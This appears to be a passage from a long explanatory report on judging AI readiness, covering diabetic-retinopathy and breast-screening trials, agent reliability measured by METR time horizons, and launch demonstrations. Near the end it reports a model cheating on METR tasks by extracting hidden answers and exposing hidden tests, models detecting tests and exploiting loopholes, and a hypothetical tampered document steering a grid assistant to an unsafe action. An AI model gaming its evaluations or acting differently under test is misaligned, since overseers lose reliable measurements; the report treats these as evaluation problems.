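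The researchers discussed the targets with the FDA beforehand and set them at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the manufacturer away from it until the end. Ordinary staff of the practices, who had never photographed an eye, took the photographs after four hours of training. If the system rejected a picture, they could try up to three times, then widen the pupils with eye drops and try up to three times more. Expert photographers also took wider images and scans of the same patients, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin used these to determine who had the disease.

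IDx-DR found 173 of 198 people with the disease. The official estimates were a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and both met their targets. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below the 85% target. The formal statistical test was designed only to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, which it did comfortably.

The trial also counted rejected images. The system gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients whom the reading centre could grade, or 96.1%. Ten of the other 33 had the disease. If a clinic sends all 33 to a specialist, 183 of the 208 patients with the disease get a referral, or 88%. If it refers none of them, 83% do. The difference is small because the system rejected few patients, partly because staff could make repeated attempts and use eye drops, which nearly a quarter of patients needed.

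An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues expected sensitivity to drop in the trial and gave sensible reasons. The reading centre saw more than twice as much of the retina as the system did, beginners took the photographs, and the patients were less selected. The manufacturer paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder, but the locked software and the independent reading centre left the company little room to influence the result.

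### Use in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the FDA had cleared three such systems: IDx-DR (now sold as LumineticsCore), EyeArt and AEYE-DS. American doctors had been slow to adopt them. Shah, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in the US*, searched the records of nearly five million people with diabetes. AI accounted for 0.09% of eye examinations, according to *Doctors rarely use AI assisted screening to detect diabetic retinopathy*. The manufacturer of LumineticsCore reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Both figures can be true if each clinic screens few people, and use may have grown since Shah and colleagues collected their data.

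When clinics use AI, it can help patients get eye examinations they would otherwise miss. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in which every young patient offered AI screening during a diabetes visit completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of those given an ordinary referral. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) reports that African American patients were more likely to be referred for an eye examination if an AI tool had screened them, though the researchers called that finding exploratory.

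Approved systems differ widely in accuracy. Retinal Physician describes an independent test of eight systems, all cleared for sale in Europe, on about 200,000 screening visits in London. Among people with no visible retinopathy, the false alarm rate ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. England screens about 2.2 million people a year, and roughly 65% have no visible retinopathy, so the system with the lowest rate would send photographs of about 62,000 of these people to human graders each year, and the system with the highest would send about 880,000. In a similar test of seven systems on American veterans, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. A published study in which one system matched specialists may therefore not apply to the system a hospital buys.

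Google's program has the largest published record after deployment. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, took a random sample of about 1% of patients screened at 45 sites in southern India, where the program had by then screened 600,000 people. For the severe forms of the disease, the program's sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. Only 3.7% of these patients had severe disease, so just over half of the program's severe results were correct. The few severe cases that it graded too low still received a referral.

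Those figures cover 3,941 patients. The other 596 in the sample, or 13%, had photographs too poor to grade. Google's *Supporting a healthier and greener India with our AI* says the company has licensed the program to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to provide about six million free screenings over ten years. If 13% of those screenings also produced unusable photographs, nearly 800,000 people would need a second photograph or an examination by a specialist.

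## Breast screening: from headline accuracy to a randomised trial

Google built its eye program for countries with too few specialists to read the photographs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind such programs, expected AI to leave the world with too many radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Breast screening looked like an obvious place for this to start, because its radiologists read hundreds of images a week and nearly all are normal.

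### "People should stop training radiologists now"

Hinton gave this advice on stage at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists, though he allowed that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on the stage pushed back. Gans usefully separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Even if a program reads scans better than a doctor, hospitals need fewer radiologists only if reading scans is nearly all that radiologists do, and if faster reading doesn't lead other doctors to order more scans.

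By 2026 the ten years were almost up and radiologists were doing well. Their average salary in 2025 was $571,000 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, in Fortune). The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, and the American College of Radiology expected the supply of radiologists to grow by another 26% over 30 years. Imperial College London puts Britain's shortfall at 29%, or almost 2,000 radiologists. Fewer trainees would have made that shortage worse, and the young doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

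Hinton has since told the *New York Times* that he thought too narrowly about image analysis and expected progress too soon, as The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports. He still thinks he was right about the direction, and now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate.

### Beating radiologists on stored mammograms

In many countries two specialists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a further reader or a panel settles disagreements. American programmes mostly use one reader. On 1 January 2020, *Nature* published a study in which Scott Mayer McKinney of Google Health and colleagues compared an AI system with specialist readers on stored mammograms, including those of almost 26,000 women from three hospital groups in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The system reduced false alarms and missed cancers, according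 to AuntMinnie's *AI performs well in large-scale breast screening study* (2020).

Later that year Benjamin Haibe-Kains and other scientists objected in the same journal that the paper lacked the code and details of method that outsiders would need to check how Google had built and trained the program. In 2021 a review in the *BMJ* by Karoline Freeman and colleagues gave reason for caution about the whole field. In the large studies that compared AI with the original radiologists' decisions, 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. The systems that had been more accurate than a radiologist were so in small laboratory studies. Programs have improved since the review.

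Stored images are useful because researchers already know which women went on to develop cancer. But the program's answers don't affect anyone's care, and no radiologist has to decide whether to believe them. Google's later work shows how much that can matter.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a newer version of the system on the stored mammograms of 115,973 women. They counted every cancer found within 39 months of the screening, including those the readers had missed. Of the women with cancer, the program had flagged 54.1% and the first human reader 43.7%, though the program also raised slightly more false alarms. It flagged 25% of the "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose between screenings, after a mammogram that the readers had passed as clear. Matias and Shetty, in *How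 AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK*, highlighted that figure on Google's blog and called the research a turning point.

Kelly and colleagues then ran the program at 12 screening sites in London, without using its results in anyone's care. In the first weeks it flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The program still ranked mammograms well from least to most suspicious, with an area under the curve of 0.98. But the researchers had set its threshold on images from around 2016, and by 2023 that threshold flagged far too many women. Newer X-ray machines may explain part of this, because in the stored images the program had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, still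 above the readers' 4.7%.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, examined what doctors do with the program's warnings. They again used stored mammograms, but asked 22 readers to settle the cases that would have gone to a second look, first with two human readers and then with the program replacing the second. Of 136 women with interval cancers, either the program or the first reader had flagged 44, but only 12 were still flagged after the second look. Two human readers had flagged 21, of whom 8 were still flagged after the second look. The program's lead had shrunk from 23 women to four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

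The readers had some grounds for overruling the program. Counting cancers of every kind, they overruled it on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly flagged. The researchers knew where the tumour was in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of the 84 the program had marked the wrong place. But in 24 cases it had marked only the tumour.

### How the Swedish trial worked

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, in which human readers worked with an AI program in ordinary screening. Women aged 40 to 80 in four places in southwest Sweden learned of the trial in their screening invitations and could opt out. After the radiographer had taken a woman's images, the hospital's computer randomly assigned the woman to one of two groups.

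In the comparison group, radiologists read each examination twice, as usual. In the AI group, a Dutch program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores and, for scores of 8 to 10, marks on suspicious spots. Because a radiologist read every examination, the trial tested a way of dividing the work, not AI against doctors.

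Tesla's drivers choose when to switch the software on, but no radiologist could pick the easy mammograms for the AI group, because a computer assigned the groups. It did so only after the radiographers took the images, and neither they nor the women knew the assignment, so a radiographer could not take more care with one group. The radiologists did know, since they could see the scores.

The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They required the AI group to have at least three cancers detected per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, so the trial continued. In total, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to the trial groups between April 2021 and December 2022.

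### What "not worse" means

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not increase this number by more than a margin fixed beforehand, which statisticians call non-inferiority. They did not set out to prove that AI would reduce it. Non-inferiority is a sensible goal when the new method has another advantage, such as halving radiologists' work.

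A small trial nearly always fails to find a significant difference between two groups, so the lack of one doesn't show that the groups are equally good. In a non-inferiority trial, the researchers instead calculate a 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups and check that even its worst end lies inside the margin. A small trial fails this check because its interval is wide.

MASAI's margin was 20%. The comparison group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so the margin allowed for up to 35 extra interval cancers in every 100,000 women. Whether that increase would be acceptable in return for the saved work is a matter of judgement.

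Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group, which is 0.88 times the rate in the comparison group. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 women. The uncertainty of such a ratio depends on both counts, and on a logarithmic scale it is

1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93) ≈ 0.297

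Since e^0.297 is about 1.346, the interval runs from 0.88 / 1.346 to 0.88 × 1.346, or from 0.65 to 1.18, which matches the limits that Gommers and colleagues give. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the AI group passed. It would have failed with a 15% margin, which is why researchers have to fix the margin before they see the data. With the same ratio, a trial a tenth of the size would have had an upper limit of about 2.25, so it would have shown almost nothing.

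The interval also includes 1, which means no difference, so the trial did not prove that AI reduced interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain nevertheless told journalists in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that AI-assisted screening had "achieved a 12% reduction". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, more accurately calls the reduction nonsignificant. By the formula given for Watson's missing trial, a study with a good chance of confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 would need nearly 590,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had.

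### The results in order

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results, on workload and cancers found at screening.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
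| of which in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings with AI. The saving in time could be smaller if radiologists take longer over each examination when they read alone or have marks to check.

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, and the confidence interval of 9% to 51% leaves little doubt that the increase was real. False alarms hardly changed. Subtracting the cancers from the recalls leaves 772 women in the AI group who had more tests without having cancer, against 765 in the other group. The program therefore didn't find more cancers simply by flagging more women.

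### Why finding more cancers is not enough

An increase in detected cancers can mislead in two ways. First, some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding them leads to surgery or radiotherapy that she did not need. This problem, called overdiagnosis, is a particular worry with in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond where they began and in some cases never will. Second, an earlier diagnosis may not change the outcome. If a woman would die of her cancer at 70 regardless of treatment, finding it at 64 instead of 67 doubles the time she survives after diagnosis but does not lengthen her life.

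Interval cancers are much less subject to these problems. They are usually found because a woman has a symptom, and they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. A program cannot lower their number by finding harmless tumours, but it could by recalling nearly everyone, so the steady rate of false alarms also matters.

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening. If all of these would otherwise have surfaced before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, from 93 to fewer than 20. They fell by about 11, and even at the favourable end of the confidence interval the fall would be only about 33. So most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, perhaps larger and harder to treat, and others might never have done any harm.

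The types of additional cancer found are mildly reassuring. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. About half of the additional in situ cancers were of the most aggressive grade, with no increase in the least aggressive grade. The European panel takes the pattern among the invasive cancers as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. The number of cancers found at the women's next screening would be better evidence, because a group whose tumours were caught early should have fewer cancers at that point.

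The rise in sensitivity must be interpreted with the same care. In MASAI, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers, so in the AI group it was 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5%. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, although no woman would have been better off.

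No program could prevent every interval cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 69% of cases they saw nothing suspicious, even though they knew that cancer had followed. If Swedish cases are similar, catching everything a radiologist could see would prevent about three in ten interval cancers, and a true fall of 12% would be about two-fifths of that.

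### What MASAI leaves open

Breast screening is meant to reduce deaths from breast cancer, but MASAI has no result on deaths. Follow-up lasted two years, and showing a difference in deaths would take many more women and much longer follow-up. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who commented on the trial for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that it took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that the radiologists had moderate to high experience. He also noted that the researchers did not record race or ethnicity or assess whether the system was worth its cost.

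The readers' experience may be the most important of these. The AI group's safety depended on one radiologist carefully reading mammograms that the program had already scored as low risk. A less experienced or more hurried reader could easily become complacent, as researchers have long seen in people who supervise reliable machines.

Hospitals may also buy a different version of the software from the one used in MASAI, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for version 1.7, while the share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. In the Swedish arrangement, version 2.1 would send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists. That looks like an improvement,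 but the trial's results strictly apply only to version 1.7.

### Other trials and national programmes

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review, discusses MASAI alongside two other prospective studies. In ScreenTrustCAD, also Swedish, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%). AI alone found 2% fewer, which was also non-inferior, and this is about the closest the evidence comes to what Hinton predicted. In AI-STREAM, in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. The review calculates a combined estimate for the three studies but advises against using it, because the studies used AI in different ways and addressed different questions. These results do not settle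 whether AI prevents interval cancers.

Other evidence comes from programmes that have already adopted AI. In Germany, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers its use across the national programme. The European panel cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. MASAI also found an increase, but in these two studies the women or the radiologists in the two groups may have differed in other ways, and a higher detection rate does not rule out overdiagnosis.

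British results have also been good. In March 2026 the University of Aberdeen's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reported that screening with a program called Mia detected 10.4% more cancers in the NHS region of Grampian. It said Mia could also cut workload by more than 30%. The program's maker was part of the research team. The NHS programme required two human readers for each mammogram, so replacing one of them with a program would require changing the national guidelines, as Kelly and colleagues point out. HospiMedica reports that a larger British trial, EDITH, will compare different AI tools across 30 sites. The trial could show whether MASAI's results hold for systems other than Transpara.

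## General-purpose AI agents: done once and done every time

Developers now also sell programs meant for nearly any work people do at a computer. Unlike a breast-screening program, such a program has no single failure rate, because the rate depends on the tasks users give it.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Given a goal, such as finding out why a website loads slowly, it takes a step, uses the result to choose the next one, and continues until it judges the job done. That can take hundreds of steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later ones. If each step goes right 99% of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance of getting 100 steps right is about 37% (0.99^100). Agents can sometimes repair their own mistakes, but the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists recovery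 from basic errors in longer jobs among the difficulties that leading systems still had.

### Launch videos

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which a person draws a duck, moves objects around a table and makes hand gestures, while a voice comments almost at once. Google said in a note under the video that it had cut the delays and shortened the replies, but did not disclose that the conversation had never taken place in that form. It then confirmed to Bloomberg that its staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed their prompts. In one scene Gemini appears to recognise rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures, but Google's blog post showed that the model had received pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that this was a game.

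The replies were genuine, so the video showed something Gemini could do. But viewers could not see the help it had received, and anyone who held up a hand to a camera and waited for a reply would have had a very different experience.

OpenAI published many more numbers when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes demonstrations in which Astra laid out printed circuit boards and turned 3D models into game-like environments. The demonstrations show that Astra can lay out a board, but not how many of its boards would work. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that measures how efficiently a program picks up new skills. It did so with a special software layer that rival developers could not use, and it scored 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software. Neither figure is false, and a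 customer who uses OpenAI's own tools may get results closer to the higher one. The 37-point difference shows how much an agent's performance can depend on the software around the model.

### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known measure in this field is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an agent completes in half of its attempts.

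*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, times them on most of its tasks, and averages the times of their successful attempts. Each agent then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

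A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents typically finish them several times faster. The horizon does not mean that an agent can do whatever an office worker does in two hours, because the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that a computer can check. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new employee could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project would need less time. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

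The longest horizons are estimated from little data. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

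The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the growth rate changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR may be underrating the agents.

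### From half the time to 99 times in 100

In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts the 80% horizon at over three hours, while Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at four, read from METR's chart. A company that needs the job done four times in five therefore has to give the agent tasks about a fifth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizon.

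Most employers would want better than four in five. METR's curve is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so anyone can extend it. On such a curve the odds of success, meaning successes per failure, are

p / (1 − p) = (T / t)^k

where p is the chance of success, T is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1. If the two horizons are 16 and four hours, then 4 = (16/4)^k, so k is 1. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which the curve reaches at 16/99 of an hour, or about ten minutes. If the 80% horizon is three hours, k is about 0.83 and the 99% horizon falls to about four minutes.

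| Chance of success | Task length if the 80% horizon is 3 hours | Task length if it is 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 8 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 14 seconds | 58 seconds |

The last two rows extrapolate well beyond what METR has measured, and they are sensitive to the inputs. If the true 50% horizon were 24 hours and the 80% horizon still four hours, the agent would be better at long tasks, but the calculated 99% horizon would drop from ten minutes to four because the curve would be flatter. The figures show only that the agent is probably 99% reliable on tasks that take minutes, not hours.

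METR publishes no 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Broken tasks would also affect it much more. If one task in a hundred has a faulty answer key, no agent can score above 99%, which hardly changes a 50% horizon but means that only a perfect agent could reach 99%.

### The same task again

An agent with a 50% success rate may fail at the same tasks every time, as the imaginary hospital shuttle did on every wet day. METR found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

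If the agent has an even chance on each task in the mixed group, someone who picks a task at random and runs it six times has a 66% chance of seeing at least one success and a 34% chance of seeing six. If every run were an independent coin toss, the chances would be 98% and 1.6%. A success on a task is therefore much better evidence about that task than the coin-toss model implies, and a company could in principle find the tasks that always work and give the agent only those.

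Six runs are too few to identify tasks that an agent completes every time. At 95% confidence, six successes in six runs rule out only failure rates above about 39%, so some of METR's "every time" tasks may fail one time in five.

Some benchmarks count only consistent success. The best known is τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024. Its agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline while following that business's rules. The benchmark measures how often an agent gets the same task right in all of several runs. The best agents at the time completed fewer than half the tasks on average, and in the shop they had less than a 25% chance of getting a task right in all of eight runs. Current agents are much stronger, so those scores are out of date, but the scoring rule is still a good one for anything that customers will use daily.

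Repeating a task measures only one part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues distinguish consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. An agent that books hospital appointments is consistent if the same request produces the same correct booking on Monday and on Tuesday. It is robust if it still books correctly when the patient misspells the clinic's name or the calendar responds slowly. It is predictable if its users can tell beforehand, or at least at the time, which bookings will go wrong. Safety concerns how bad the failures are. Booking the wrong hour, for example, is a smaller mistake than cancelling someone's operation. The researchers tested 14 models and found that large gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

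Predictability is especially important when a person is supposed to check the work. An agent that stops and reports that it can't finish wastes some of its user's time, but one that hands over a wrong result that looks finished may waste far more. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction.

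An automatic check can also count cheating as success. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, which makes the unflattering finding more credible.

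### Is the gap closing?

The 80% horizon has grown fast too. In August 2025 METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). Less than a year later, Mythos Preview reached three or four hours at 80%, seven to ten times as long. Some of that increase comes from the change of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If its 80% horizon had risen as much, the real growth would be about five- or sixfold.

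The 50% horizon grew at about the same speed, so the ratio between the two has changed little, from 5.5 for GPT-5 to between 4 and 5.3 for Mythos Preview. But reliability on tasks of a fixed length has improved a lot. On the kind of curve METR fits, GPT-5 would fail about one in three one-hour tasks, and Mythos Preview between one in 11 and one in 17. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend. If the 99% horizon doubled every 131 days, the pace METR measured for the 50% horizon since 2023, it would rise from four or ten minutes and reach an hour in 2027.

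That forecast applies to tasks that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of models on work relevant to AI research, done for an update in November 2026. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to an MIT Technology Review account relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on some abilities was still exponential. But when models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, the staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train agents largely by rewarding answers that a computer can verify, so slower progress on matters of judgement is unsurprising.

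OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, in the work of the company's own researchers, agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

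Fitting a curve like METR's to the two October figures, with each group of tasks placed near its middle, gives OpenAI's agents a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes, up from 51 minutes in March. Their 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. But two points are very little to fit a curve to. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes.

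Naam also estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the reported success rates to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the popular forecasts imply.

Definitions explain part of this difference. METR times capable people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster, so a four-hour METR task could take an OpenAI researcher half an hour. The estimates that Naam criticises are also extrapolations for newer models, not METR's measurements. And researchers probably hand over harder jobs as agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. Still, these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 16 minutes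 and several hours, and a hospital's work would probably resemble OpenAI's more than METR's tidy tasks.

### What a hospital or a power grid would need

The success rate a hospital needs from an agent depends on what happens after a mistake. Suppose an agent prepares 500 prescriptions a day and a pharmacist checks them all. If the agent is right 99% of the time, it makes five errors a day. If the pharmacist catches 95% of those, one wrong prescription reaches a patient every four days. At 99.99%, the agent makes one error every 20 days, and one reaches a patient about every 400 days, provided the pharmacist doesn't become complacent because errors are so rare.

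Equipment that controls a grid or an aircraft without a person checking each action has to be far more reliable. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Sifakis (2026) puts the failure rate required for safety-critical tasks on the order of 10^-8 per hour, which he considers impossible to reach with AI components at present. At that rate, a single device would run for about 11,400 years between failures on average. But a country with a thousand such devices would still have a failure about every 11 years.

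An agent that succeeds on 99% of its four-minute or ten-minute tasks fails about once in every 7 to 17 hours of work, measured in human time. That is roughly ten million times the rate of 10^-8 failures per hour that Sifakis's standard allows. The comparison is crude, because most failures in METR's tests are unfinished programming jobs that hurt nobody, but no plausible correction would eliminate a difference that large. Nobody could confirm a rate as low as Sifakis's by counting failures in trials, either.

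Keeping a person in charge of the grid doesn't remove the problem. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a hypothetical assistant that helps electricity network operators diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a document the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts it. An assistant could pass thousands of ordinary trials and still fail in this way, because nobody in those trials was trying to make it fail. Thapa and colleagues recommend restricting what such a system can do on its own, requiring human approval for consequential actions, and making sure operators can undo them.

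Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is close to GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, the length of task it is estimated to complete four times in five. "Reliably" may therefore mean an 80% success rate, which would be poor for work such as dispensing medicine. In a foreword to the same report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw describes global AI risk management frameworks as immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

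Bengio and colleagues also report that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. An agent that behaves differently when it detects a test can pass every test while its failure rate in real use remains unknown.

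## Methods and rules that separate a demonstration from evidence of readiness

If an agent can behave better whenever it detects a test, nobody should rely on a single test. Doctors, engineers and regulators put a system through several steps between its first display and routine use, because each step can expose faults that the others miss. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of programs that help choose heart-rhythm drugs, describes a typical sequence for medicine. Developers first check the program on old records, then on records from other places and later years. Next they run it on new patients without showing doctors the output. A small study of how doctors use it follows, then a randomised trial, then monitoring after release. Driverless cars go through similar steps, with test tracks, safety drivers and small service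 areas.

### Five questions for any demonstration

A demonstration comes before all of this, and a few questions are enough to find out how much it is worth.

| Question | An answer that makes the display useful as evidence | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the conditions? | Chance, or somebody with no stake in the result | Google tested its eye program only on photographs clear enough to grade |
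| How many attempts were there? | The full number, including failures and earlier versions | Google has not said how many tries its cars needed for the ten 100-mile routes |
| What help did people give? | A log of every intervention, including remote ones | Google's staff typed the prompts behind the 2023 Gemini video |
| What did the makers prepare? | Nothing specific to this route, patient or question | Tesla spent weeks filming the studio lot before the Cybercab event |
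| What counts as a failure? | A definition written down before the first run | Tesla reported no "notable incidents" without defining the term |

Good answers let a viewer work out roughly what conclusions a demonstration supports, based on the numbers of successes and failures, but they don't turn it into a test. A company that knows the answers can give them in a few minutes, so a refusal is also informative, although a small firm may have kept poor records.

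The number of attempts behind a result matters in scientific papers as well as films. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field up to January 2023 in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*. They found that researchers mostly competed on best-case performance and normally did not report how much a result changed when they repeated the training from a different random starting point. Researchers also often tuned their methods on the same test whose results they reported. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a program, each really 80% accurate, and tries them all on the same 100 questions. If their errors are unrelated, the best score will typically be about 87% by chance alone. The team can avoid this error by keeping back a separate set of questions and using it only once, to test the version it has chosen.

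### Readiness levels

In the 1970s NASA proposed a scale of technology readiness levels to judge how close an invention was to use in space. The scale now has nine levels, from an observed basic principle to a system proven on missions. The US Departments of Defense and Energy also adopted it. The imaginary hospital shuttle illustrates the upper levels, which are the relevant ones here.

| Level | NASA's description, shortened | The hospital shuttle |
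|---|---|---|
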